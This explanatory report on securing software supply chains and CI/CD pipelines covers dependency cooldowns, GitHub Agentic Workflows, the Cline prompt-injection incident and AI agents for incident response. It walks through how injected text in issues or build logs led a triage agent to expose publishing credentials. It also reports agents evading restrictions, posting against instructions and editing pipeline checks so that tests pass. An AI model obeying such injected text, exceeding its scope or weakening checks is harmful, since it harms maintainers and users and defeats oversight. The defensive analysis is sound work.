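Dependabot and Renovate both skip the cooldown for security updates, as in the last column. The exception applies only once the vulnerability has an advisory in the database. If the maintainers publish a fix on Monday but nobody adds the vulnerability until Wednesday, the bot treats the fix as an ordinary update for two days. The exception can also let through a release that is only an hour old, so someone should confirm that the advisory names that version as the fix before merging it.

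Much of the detection of bad releases doesn't depend on victims, so the common worry that nobody would discover them if everyone waited is only partly true. Elastic learned of ChainDrop from an automated monitor of new npm packages, and GitHub scans every version that npm receives, with a person confirming each detection before the company acts. Scanners do miss some malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases that had got past npm's scanning. Malware that does nothing until people use the package would also take longer to find if fewer people installed it early. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

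Few projects set a Dependabot cooldown before one became the default. Tanaka and colleagues found a cooldown in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories (9%) by the end of April 2026, most often seven days. Another project's configuration file appeared to set a four-day cooldown, but it used "default" instead of "default-days", so Dependabot didn't wait at all.

The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is inconvenience. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide seven-day wait that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones he looked at were ordinary releases.

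### Ways around a cooldown

Dependabot's cooldown applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer or coding agent who runs an install command can still get a version published five minutes ago. Package managers such as npm, pnpm and uv therefore have their own waiting periods, and Gooding (2026), in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, announced an optional one for the programming language Rust. Jurković's company puts a proxy between its machines and the public registries, so the waiting period applies to both people and agents. StepSecurity sells a check that blocks pull requests that introduce an npm package version less than two days old.

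The waiting period can also miss indirect dependencies. The shop may wait three days for the rounding package and still receive an hour-old package that the rounding package needs. According to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*, Renovate leaves these packages to the package manager. With npm, Renovate requests versions older than the cutoff. If the existing lock file already contains a newer package, npm reports an error, and Renovate retries without the limit and logs a warning. Renovate recommends setting a waiting period in the package manager as well.

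A bot can also open its pull request too early. Before version 44.3.1, Renovate did this for digest updates, in which a label such as "v7" stays the same but points to new content. It marked the pull request as pending, but the pipeline could still start, according to VulnCheck's *renovate before 44.3.1 authentication bypass via digest updates*. If the tests then installed the update, the pending status gave no protection.

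A second waiting period needs its own exception for urgent fixes. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes how a one-day wait in pnpm held back a security fix for the web framework React. The developer exempted React and a few related packages and kept the wait for everything else. Such an exemption should have an end date, or a later malicious React release will skip the wait too.

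### What can merge automatically

Automatic merging is suitable for a patch to a package the shop already uses, once the release is three days old and the tests have passed. The tests need to cover how the shop uses the package. For the rounding package, they need to check actual prices, because a test that only loads the checkout page would pass even if every total were wrong.

Other changes need a person, even if they appear in the same kind of pull request.

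| Change | What the person should find out |
|---|---|
| A new package, direct or indirect | Whether the shop needs it, and whether the name belongs to the intended project |
| A major version | What the release notes list as breaking, and what an agent changed to make the build pass |
| A new or altered install script | What the script runs, and whether the package works without it |
| A new maintainer | Whether the previous maintainer announced the handover |
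| A security fix that skips the cooldown | Whether the advisory names this version |

Since July 2026, npm has made install scripts easier to control by skipping them unless the project approves them, and it records the approval in the project's manifest (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). But if a package fails because npm skipped its script, approving the script may be the quickest way for an agent that repairs builds to get the build to pass. The list of approved scripts should therefore have the same protection as the pipeline's configuration.

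A new maintainer deserves attention because a patient attacker can defeat a cooldown. The attackers behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, spent a long time gaining the maintainer's trust before they added it. Stolen accounts are a more sudden danger. GitHub now makes important npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after their email address is changed or a recovery code is used, which gives the real owner time to react.

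A code review agent may not receive the information it needs to notice any of this. Cloudflare's AI reviewers don't receive lock files, so a separate check has to cover them. A short script can compare the old and new lock files, list every added package, look up each version's age and known vulnerabilities, and request a person's approval when a change falls into one of the categories above. The script gives the same result each time. It should run on every pull request, including those Dependabot didn't open, because a coding agent might add a package whose name it invented.

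## How GitHub Agentic Workflows limit what an agent can write

An agent that investigates a failed build has to read a lot, including the code, logs and recent changes, but it usually needs to write only one comment or pull request. GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions, therefore gives the agent read-only access. Separate jobs carry out the few kinds of writing that the team has allowed in advance.

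GitHub (2026) introduced the tool as a technical preview in February 2026. GitHub moved it to public preview on June 11. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that it became generally available on October 28, on both free and paid plans. GitHub hasn't disclosed how many teams have used it since then. The company intends it to work alongside the pipeline, so ordinary workflows still run the tests and releases.

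### From plain English to a workflow file

A project maintainer writes a file in Markdown, a simple text format. The settings at the top determine when the workflow runs, what the agent may read, which websites it may contact and what kinds of things it may write. Below them, the maintainer describes the task in ordinary English, for example "find out why the build failed and explain the likely cause in a comment".

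A command then compiles this file into a standard GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub calls the result a lock file, although it is unrelated to the lock files that record dependencies. Both files go into the repository, so colleagues can review changes to them like any other code.

The compiler runs in strict mode by default, and refuses to compile a workflow that gives the agent write permissions or uses a wildcard to set which addresses it can contact. It also ties each third-party component to an exact version, so nobody can later replace the contents under the same label. But it can't judge the English instructions, so a person has to review them. "Fix whatever is wrong" compiles just as well as a careful description of the task. GitHub advises teams to treat the Markdown as code and keep it short.

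### One failed build, step by step

Suppose the web shop's build fails on the pull request that updates the rounding package to version 2.4. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* includes a sample configuration that would suit this case. It lets the agent read the code and the records of pipeline runs, but write only new issues and comments.

The failure triggers the workflow. Before the agent starts, one job checks whether whoever caused the run has the required role. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes another job that cleans up text people have written on GitHub. This job removes links to untrusted sites, disables mentions that would notify other users, and turns hidden comments into visible text. GitHub lists issue titles, descriptions and comments as the text it cleans, but not build logs, so an instruction inside an error message may still reach the model.

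The agent then runs in a container, an isolated environment on a virtual machine. It can search the code and read the log, but its GitHub tools can't change anything. In a public repository, a filter also keeps the agent from seeing issues and comments written by people who aren't owners, members or collaborators, unless the team changes that setting.

The agent needs to communicate with GitHub and the model's supplier, which both require credentials. Other containers hold the credentials and forward the agent's requests. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent with a command line could otherwise find credentials in configuration files, logs and the memory of running programs. An attacker could then trick it into publishing them.

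All the agent's web traffic goes through a firewall with a list of permitted addresses. The shop might allow only the basics and the npm registry, where the rounding package comes from. The firewall drops requests to any other address, whatever prompted them.

The agent finds that version 2.4 returns the text "12.40" where the checkout expects a number. It can't post this finding itself, so it produces a structured request that names an operation, "add comment", and contains the proposed comment. The workflow stores the request until the agent has finished.

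Ordinary code then checks that the team has allowed the requested operation, limits how often the agent may request it, and removes unwanted links and known passwords. A second model examines the request, any code changes and the original instructions for signs of an attack. It runs in its own job, where it can't write to the repository. If it reports a threat, the workflow blocks the write or holds it for review, depending on the team's settings.

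Finally, a separate job posts the comment. This job can write to issues and their discussions but can't change the code. GitHub calls the operations that such jobs can perform "safe outputs". Teams can also require a person to approve any of these jobs before it starts, according to Rojas.

The shop could also let the agent propose repairs. The job that opens the pull request needs permission to write code to the repository, because it has to create a branch for the proposed change. Its token therefore allows more than opening a pull request. The safeguard is the job's fixed program, which uses the token only to open the pull request.

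When GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, it promised that they would never merge pull requests automatically and that people would always review and approve them. But according to GitHub's *Copilot code review*, the company's own AI reviewer can now approve pull requests. A team that wants a person to decide should require approval from a named human owner, as Anthropic recommends for Claude Ship.

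### When the model believes an attacker

Suppose an attacker controls version 2.4 and has put an instruction for AI agents into its error message. The agent reads the message in the log and follows the instruction. The next table compares two setups. In the first, a maintainer runs a coding agent directly in a standard workflow, with a token that can write to the whole repository. The second uses the read-only agent from the example.

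| What the deceived agent attempts | Standard workflow with a broad token | Read-only agent with comments and issues allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Push code to the main branch | Succeeds unless a branch rule prevents it | Fails, because no permitted operation changes code |
| Copy the deployment key | Succeeds if the job holds the key | Fails, because the agent's container doesn't hold it |
| Send the code to the attacker's server | Succeeds | Fails, because the server isn't on the list |
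| Open 500 issues | Succeeds, up to GitHub's general limits | Opens only the number the team allows |
| Post a false explanation of the failure | Succeeds | Succeeds unless a check catches it |

In a standard workflow, the agent shares a machine with the credentials and every other program in the job. This works well for fixed scripts, but an agent can be tricked, and the main protection is the model's ability to recognize the attempt. A maintainer may also grant a token with broad permissions because one task in ten needs it, which gives every other run the same permissions.

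Splitting reading from writing limits the damage because the writing job doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Even if an attacker fully controls the agent, it can only request one of the permitted operations. The issue-sorting agent in the Cline compromise, described in the next section, had too much access and no such limit.

The split is weaker against leaks. An agent that can read private code and write public comments can copy that code into a comment, even without permission to change code. GitHub warns against combining private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, Noma Security disclosed in July 2026 that a workflow with overly broad access could expose private content. An agent that diagnoses builds for a public project should therefore have access only to that project.

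The second model is useful but can't be the only protection. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, and it reads output that the attacker may have influenced, so the same attack could fool both. GitHub's security documentation gives no figure for how many attacks the scan catches. Teams can add conventional scanners that look for passwords and dangerous code. These would also help find secrets that the workflow doesn't remove, such as a password that a developer once pasted into the code, because the workflow removes only the values that its own configuration refers to.

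The maintainer can also undo the protection. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) says it doesn't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If the shop adds a job that holds the deployment key and acts on the agent's output, that job's safety depends on whoever wrote it. The design also depends on the container and firewall working, and GitHub acknowledges that a flaw in either could defeat the protections built on them.

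### Out-of-scope actions without an attacker

These limits are necessary even when nobody is attacking. GitHub warns that an agent may use tools in unintended ways, or try to get around its restrictions, to complete its task. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had acted outside its assigned scope in a simulation.

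If the workflow's permitted operations don't include posting and the agent has no other credentials, the agent can't post, even if the model ignores an instruction not to. Without those limits, the instruction works only if the model follows it.

### What the permitted operations can still do

A wrong diagnosis can pass the checks as easily as a right one. If the build machine has run out of disk space and the agent blames the rounding package, its comment is still the right type, within the limit and free of passwords. The developer goes back to version 2.3, and the next build fails too. The checks on safe outputs only limit what an agent may do, so the team still has to measure how often its diagnoses are correct.

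A small permission can also have large effects elsewhere. If the shop's release tool deploys every pull request labelled "ready", an agent that can add labels can in effect deploy. A misleading comment, such as "This test is known to be flaky, so the failure can be ignored", may persuade a tired developer to merge a real payment bug. Before allowing an operation, the team should find out which programs and people act on its result.

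Requiring approval for each write helps only if the approver reads what the agent wants to write. GitHub can record that someone approved a write, but not whether they read it. If the shop's engineers had to approve 40 harmless comments a day, they would probably stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for pull requests and for labels that trigger further actions, and to let comments through without it. A preview mode lets a team see what the agent would write before allowing any of it.

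An agent can also waste money without exceeding its permissions. GitHub measures model use in credits worth one cent each. It says that, by default, a run stops at 1,000 credits ($10), and a workflow that has used 5,000 ($50) in 24 hours skips the agent after that. These caps limit the bill from any one workflow, but 20 workflows that reached the daily limit every day would still cost $30,000 a month. Once a workflow that diagnoses failed builds reaches its daily limit, later failures may also go undiagnosed.

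One bad run can account for much of the cost. In an example on GitHub's website, six runs cost $2.57 in total, and the one that reached its cap made up 39% of that. A bug in the tool may also raise the cost. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) from April mentions a fix for a loop that was "quietly consuming millions of tokens", the units of text by which suppliers charge for models. GitHub describes its cost figures as estimates, so a team should check them against the supplier's invoice. The machine time for the workflow's jobs costs extra.

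### When agents edit the pipeline

The most consequential change an agent can propose is to the pipeline itself. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, January 2026) examined how often agents propose such changes, using 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in public GitHub projects. Of these, 8,031, in 1,605 repositories, changed files in YAML, a format that many programs use for their settings.

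In the study, about 1.1% of agents' file changes were to pipeline configuration (7,817 of 711,923). The study's summary gives 3.25%, but that is the share for all YAML files (23,161 changes). Agents changed pipeline files in 2,383 pull requests, about one in 14. This share is higher because a single edit is enough for a pull request to count. Almost all of the pipeline edits (96.77%) were to GitHub Actions.

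Ghaleb then compared these pull requests with the rest.

| Agent | Merged, with pipeline changes | Merged, without | Successful runs, with pipeline changes | Successful runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
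| All five | 67.8% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 74.9% |

Overall, developers merged pull requests with pipeline changes slightly less often than those without, but for Devin and Copilot they merged them clearly more often. The overall gap may therefore depend as much on which agents made the changes as on how strictly people reviewed them. The success rates come from 99,930 workflow runs, and the overall difference of 0.7 percentage points is small enough to be chance.

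The data don't fully support Ghaleb's conclusion that agents' pipeline changes are as reliable as their other code and that most may not need extra scrutiny. A successful run is good evidence about ordinary code because the pipeline that checks the code is separate from the change. When an agent edits the pipeline, it may be changing the check itself. If it removes the payment test from the shop's pipeline, the run succeeds, and if a developer merges the change, it counts as a success on both of the study's measures, merging and build success. Ghaleb acknowledges that these measures may not fully capture whether a change is correct.

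Pipeline changes would need stricter approval than other changes even if agents made no more mistakes in them, because they can alter how every other change is tested and deployed. If one edit turns off the payment test and nobody notices for three weeks, a team that merges 40 changes a week will have merged 120 changes into the main code without that test.

The volume has probably grown since Ghaleb's data, which date from October 2025 or earlier. Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* cites GitHub figures showing that more than 40% of pull requests began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

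GitHub's documentation has a sample instruction telling the scanning model to look for attempts to modify pipeline files. This is useful, but a fixed rule that requires a named owner to approve any change to those files is more reliable. The rule should also cover the agentic workflows' Markdown files and their compiled versions. Otherwise, an agent allowed to open pull requests could propose a higher budget or wider permissions for itself, and any colleague could approve them as part of a routine repair.

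Approval before the merge may still come too late to protect credentials. On GitHub, the checks on a pull request often use the workflow file from that same pull request, so an edited file can run before anyone has approved it. The shop should therefore give its deployment key only to jobs that run from the main branch.

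## The Cline incident, in which an issue-sorting agent had too much access

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in their editor or on the command line. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug by opening an issue. On December 21, 2025, the maintainers set up another agent, Anthropic's Claude, to sort and answer these reports. GitHub hadn't yet released Agentic Workflows, so Claude ran in a standard workflow, where it could use a command line. About eight weeks later, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline.

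### From a bug tracker to an unauthorized release

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in an issue could make the agent run commands, and that an attacker could use this to get Cline's publishing credentials. He reported this privately on January 1, 2026. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), his published account, lists four more attempts to reach Cline by email and direct message over the next five weeks, and the only reply he received was a ticket number.

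Khan made the weakness public on February 9. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to the project's security advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), the release was identical to the previous one except for an install script that installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. The unauthorized release didn't affect Cline's editor extensions.

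*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. This is close to Cline's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Fewer than 4,000 people may have received OpenClaw, because a pipeline can download the same package many times a day.

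StepSecurity, the company Likhith wrote for, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Unlike earlier versions, which came from Cline's pipeline with a signed record of their origin, this one came from a user account without one. If Cline had run a similar monitor that woke someone at night, it might have withdrawn the package within the hour.

### Harmless software, serious access

Cline maintains that nobody received malicious code. Rizwan calls OpenClaw a legitimate open-source project that poses no security risk, and the advisory rates the incident as low severity. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw can run commands, read the whole disk and keep a service running in the background. He also points to a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29.

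Cline's description of the damage is more convincing. The script requested the latest version of OpenClaw, which should already have contained the fix for that vulnerability. Plate also found that the installation didn't start the background service. Still, the low rating covers only what this package did. Whoever held the token could have used the same install script to steal passwords from every machine that ran it.

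### How the token probably got out

Cline confirms the workflow's settings, the failed revocation and the use of the token on February 17. Khan also showed that the attack on the agent worked in his test copy of the repository. The explanation of how the person who published 2.3.0 obtained the token is an inference, though a strong one.

Michael Bargury investigated the incident with the help of an AI tool and found a deleted issue in a public archive of GitHub activity. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an unknown account opened the issue on January 28, 12 days before Khan went public. Its title contained instructions for the sorting agent that resembled Khan's tests, which had been visible in his public copy of the repository since January 2. Whoever opened the issue can't have got the idea from Khan's article, which wasn't out yet, but may have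 got it from his test copy.

Khan had also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between January 31 and February 3. They looked like traces of a tool he had published to demonstrate such attacks. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline.

None of these sources includes a log showing the token leaving the release job, or proof that the same person opened the issue, sent the email and published the package. Bargury still attributes both the theft and the release to the unknown account with high confidence. Khan hedges with "presumably", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* with "reportedly". The Hacker News (2026) says it is unclear who was responsible but states as fact that the theft followed the route Khan had described, which goes beyond the evidence.

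The motive is even less certain. Bargury suspects a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the weakness, partly because the same account had tested a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. Plate thought the attack was closer to a prank.

### The access the task needed

Sorting an issue means reading it and adding a label. Cline gave the agent much more access than that.

| | Needed to label an issue | Granted to the agent |
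|---|---|---|
| Reading | The issue and the list of labels | The issue, the whole repository and the web |
| Writing on GitHub | Adding a label | Writing to issues in general |
| Commands | None | Any command on the job's machine |
| Files | None | Creating and editing files on that machine |
| Storage shared with other jobs | None | Reading and writing |

Cline also wanted the agent to write a first reply, which justifies letting it comment and perhaps search the code, but not giving it access to a command line.

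The agent's GitHub permissions were fairly modest. It could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't push code. Someone who checked only those permissions might have considered the workflow safe and missed what the agent could do with a command line and shared storage.

By default, only people with write access to a repository can trigger Anthropic's action, but Cline changed a setting so that anyone could. A month before Cline added the workflow, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) already marked this setting as risky and advised using it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that label issues. Cline used the setting for a suitable task, sorting issues, but gave the agent broader permissions than the document advised.

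### A control for each fault

Several faults had to line up before an issue could lead to a release, so Cline had several chances to prevent it.

| Fault | Control that would have broken the chain | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could supply text to an agent with powerful tools | Let only maintainers start such an agent | Specific to agents |
| The agent could run commands | Allow only a fixed operation, such as picking a label from a list | Specific to agents |
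| The sorting job shared storage with the release job | Build releases without files that other jobs have stored | Ordinary pipeline security |
| Test-release credentials could publish real releases | Use a separate package and publisher for test releases | Ordinary pipeline security |
| npm still accepted a long-lived token | Accept releases only from the pipeline | Ordinary pipeline security |
| The exposed token survived the clean-up | Confirm that npm rejects the old token | Ordinary pipeline security |

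Most of these controls are older than AI agents. The agent mattered because it gave attackers an easy way to reach the other faults. Khan points out that attackers previously had to get into a pipeline through, for example, a code contribution or a maintainer's account. At Cline, they only had to open an issue. Rizwan writes that Cline's setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to a command line.

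Better instructions to the model would have been a weak defence. Khan's injected text worked every time he tried it on his copy, which used Claude Opus 4.5. A newer model might refuse more often, but an attacker can keep opening issues until one succeeds. If GitHub's safe outputs had restricted the agent to applying labels, a successful injection could only have produced a wrong label.

Microsoft (2026) recommends a rule similar to GitHub's warning about combining private data with strangers' text, but Microsoft's rule also considers whether the agent can change things. An issue-sorting agent has to read strangers' text and add labels, so under this rule it must not hold secrets. Cline's case shows that a team must also consider the secrets in neighbouring jobs. The sorting job held a key for the AI model but no publishing credentials. Those were in the nightly release job, which the agent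 could influence through shared storage.

Pipelines use such storage, called a cache, to avoid downloading the same packages for every run. A job on the main branch can use packages that another job on that branch has stored, so a release job that uses the cache relies on every job that can write to it. Cline used the cache for its nightly test releases but not for its full releases. Downloading the packages afresh for the nightly job would have added a few minutes per night.

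That job's credentials should also have been less powerful. In the web shop, the staging credentials can't be used to replace the live shop. Cline stored its nightly credentials separately, but they could also be used to publish regular releases. The two marketplaces for its editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and the same publisher owned both the nightly and the regular extension. On npm, nightly and regular versions shared one package, so a token for one worked for the other. Khan recommends publishing test releases as a separate package, from a separate account. An attacker could still have harmed people who installed nightly versions, but not other users.

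Cline had set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a specified pipeline using short-lived credentials. But Plate infers from the package's metadata that Cline hadn't switched off the older method, so a stolen token was still enough to publish. Disabling that method would have stopped the release on February 17. The shared cache would still have been a risk, because an attacker who controls the release job can publish from inside it while it runs. The attackers behind the ChainDrop worm used a project's real release process in this way.

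### Revoking a token that still works

Someone else had probably had the token for days by the time Cline removed the workflow, so Cline needed to revoke the token to prevent further use. Cline deleted a token, then checked npm's page for the organization's tokens, which listed none as active. But according to Rizwan, the exposed token didn't appear on that page.

When Khan forwarded the anonymous email about working credentials, Cline had another chance to notice that the token was still valid. On February 11, Cline replied that it had revoked every previously issued token, and it reported that an audit had found no unauthorized releases. The audit was useful, but it could show only that nobody had misused the token so far, and six days later someone did. Cline then told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

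A direct test would have shown whether the token still worked. After revoking a token, the team can use it to make a harmless request that requires a login, which npm should reject. If the team no longer has a copy, it can compare the token's recorded fingerprint with the deleted token's. This takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on the management page being complete.

### Where an approval would have helped

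Nobody had to approve anything between the arrival of an issue and the use of the release credentials. The agent started automatically, and so did the nightly release at about 2 a.m. UTC. Cline told Khan that its production releases did require a maintainer's approval. But that approval step was in the pipeline, and someone with a valid token can publish to npm without using the pipeline.

Taking away the agent's command line is safer and faster than having a maintainer approve what it reads or runs. A maintainer who had to approve each issue before the agent read it might have noticed the strange title and caught the attack. But a maintainer who reads every issue that carefully could add the label at the same time, so the agent would save little work. Approving each command would be even slower, and a command that installs a malicious package can look routine.

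Requiring a person to approve each nightly release would have added a delay every night and probably wouldn't have caught the tampering. The reviewer would have looked at that day's code changes, but the tampered files were in the cache.

Requiring approval at npm itself would have been worth the delay. If npm had held version 2.3.0 until a maintainer confirmed it from a separate device, the team would have known that nobody at Cline had started the release. Waiting a few minutes matters little for a regular release, and an urgent fix could go through as soon as someone confirmed it.

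A careful review of the workflow file in December would have taken even less work, because Cline needed to do it only once. The reviewer would have needed to ask why an agent that sorts issues needed a command line, and what other jobs used the same cache. Cline's published accounts don't describe how it reviewed that change.

### What Cline, Anthropic and GitHub changed

Cline removed its AI sorting workflows. Rizwan writes that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no command-line access. A strictly read-only agent can't add labels, so if Cline wants automatic labels again, a separate job will have to add them.

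Cline also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and now publishes to npm only through its pipeline, without long-lived tokens. When its staff revoke a credential, they must check the credential itself to confirm that it was revoked. When Rizwan wrote on February 24, Cline was still working on an outside audit of its pipeline, a new approval process for credential changes, and deadlines for answering security reports.

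In March 2026, Anthropic changed its GitHub action to protect credentials in workflows that outsiders can trigger. The action now removes Anthropic, cloud and some other credentials from the environment of any command the agent starts. It leaves the GitHub token in place because scripts may need it, so teams still have to limit what that token can do. Teams can also turn the protection off.

Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool could still reach the credentials after the change, and reported this on April 29. Anthropic fixed the problem on May 5, six days later. Khan's report to Cline had gone 39 days without an effective response.

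In June, GitHub stopped workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the main branch's shared cache, though they can still read it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). GitHub doesn't list newly opened issues among its examples, but they fit the rule. A workflow like Cline's could still run, but an attacker could no longer use it to plant files for the nightly release. The change protects projects even if their maintainers have never heard of the problem. It doesn't help if a trusted job stores a malicious package, since jobs that start when someone pushes code can still write to the cache.

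## Flagging anomalies during and after a release

A change can pass every test and review and still fail once real customers use it. During the web shop's canary release, while only 2% of visitors have the new version, a person or a program must judge whether that version is performing worse than the old one.

Netflix had an internal system for this decision, and worked with Google to develop it into Kayenta, an open-source tool for other companies (Kaul and Phillips, *Introducing Kayenta*). Kayenta came out on April 10, 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018), long before teams used language models for such work.

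Kayenta collects key metrics, such as error rates, from the old and new versions of the software. A separate program called a judge then checks whether the new version is significantly worse, according to *How canary judgment works* in the documentation for Spinnaker, a release tool that uses Kayenta. An example in Argo Rollouts' *Kayenta* starts fresh copies of both versions and runs them side by side for an hour. Programs are often slower just after they start, so this is fairer than comparing the new version with copies of the old version that have been running for days.

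### From 75 errors to an alarm

Suppose each version handles 5,000 checkout requests. The new one fails 75 times (1.5%) and the old one 50 times (1.0%). If the versions were equally good, the best estimate of their shared error rate would be 125 in 10,000, or 1.25%. A z-score divides the observed difference by the amount that such differences typically vary by chance:

z = (0.015 − 0.010) / √(0.0125 × 0.9875 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) ≈ 2.25

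If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). At the common 5% threshold, the judge would raise an alarm. The chance that the new version is fine is a different number, because it also depends on how often the team's releases are faulty.

At that threshold, one metric gives a false alarm on 5% of good releases. If the shop tracked 50 independent metrics and rolled back on any alarm, it would reject 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of its good releases. To reduce false alarms, teams can use a stricter threshold, require the same result in several time windows, or combine the metrics into one score.

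| The judge raises an alarm if | False alarms on good releases | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any metric fails at the 5% level | 92% | Rejects nearly everything |
| Any metric fails at the 0.1% level | 5% | Misses 75 errors against 50; the new version would need 89 |
| Any metric fails at the 5% level in three windows in a row | 0.6% | Has only a 23% chance of catching a real rise from 1.0% to 1.5% in the first three windows |
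| Fewer than 45 of the 50 metrics pass | 4% | Ignores a single failed metric, even if it is payments |

Checking a metric in repeated windows reduces false alarms only if several windows must show a problem before the alarm is raised. A judge that checks one metric in ten windows and stops at the first bad result has a 40% chance of a false alarm. Pooling the requests and testing them once, at a time the team has chosen in advance, is often better. If the same error rates continued for three windows, the totals would be 225 errors against 150, with 15,000 requests per version. The z-score would be 3.9, enough for an alarm even at the 0.1% level. The team can also easily fix the weakness of the combined score by letting any one of a few critical metrics, such as failed payments, stop the release on its own.

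Real metrics are correlated. A slow database can raise response times, timeouts and abandoned baskets together, so the false-alarm rate for 50 metrics is usually below the 92% expected if they were independent, and a combined score may count one fault several times. Waiting for more data also delays the release. If the shop receives 10 checkout requests a second, a canary that gets 2% of them needs about seven hours to collect 5,000.

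### What an agent adds after the alarm

Statistics can show that the new version is worse but not why, so an AI agent can look for the cause. It might notice that the failures began three minutes after a release, find in the logs that the payment provider is rejecting amounts sent as text, and connect this with the update to the rounding package. It could then propose returning to version 2.3. This is similar to diagnosing a failed build, except that the fault continues to affect customers during the diagnosis.

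An agent's help in finding the cause of an anomaly is more useful after the full release. During a canary release, an outage at the payment provider affects both versions, so a difference between them points to the new code. Once everyone has the new version, a rise in errors could come from the release, the provider or a sale that doubled the traffic. The timing alone proves little, because a team that releases every hour will always find a release in the hour before an alarm.

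Agents can also settle on the wrong explanation too early. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on faulty systems that also had minor, unrelated disturbances. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases, they found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

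Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping live services running. Microsoft's SRE agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. Read-only commands, such as those that list applications or inspect a network, run immediately. The agent can also use source code in its investigations, and it can gather evidence from AWS and Google Cloud if the team connects them.

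Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes a team can choose between for changes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and shows buttons to approve or deny it. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve. In Microsoft's example, the agent proposes restarting an application that is using too much memory and warns that this may interrupt the service for 30 to 60 seconds. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports what it did.

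In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit approval. By June 2026, a new agent still started in Review mode, but each incident response plan defaulted to Autonomous mode. Microsoft's documentation recommends Review mode for production incidents, so a team has to change the plan's default to follow that advice.

Permissions provide a second limit. If the agent's own account can only read, the agent must ask an administrator to lend it permission for the operation, even in Autonomous mode. The result shows which administrator lent the permission, and the agent then goes back to its own account. A team that gives the agent broad permissions loses this protection. Microsoft's examples of write commands include one that assigns access rights, which few agents need for repairing a checkout.

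The approval buttons cover only changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post in Microsoft Teams without approval, although teams can add their own checks for these actions.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where the team consistently approves them. This is sensible, but a few weeks may produce only a handful of examples. If a team approves ten out of ten proposals, the true share of bad ones could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

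### AWS DevOps Agent

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, restricts its agent more tightly. The agent reads metrics, alarms, logs, the history of configuration changes, and CloudTrail, a record of who did what in the customer's account (AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* lists the permissions). The last two help it connect an alarm with a recent change. An alarm can start an investigation automatically, and the agent then presents its findings with proposed remedies. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent can write and run code while it investigates, but only in a sandbox where its requests to AWS are read-only. It can also open tickets and support cases.

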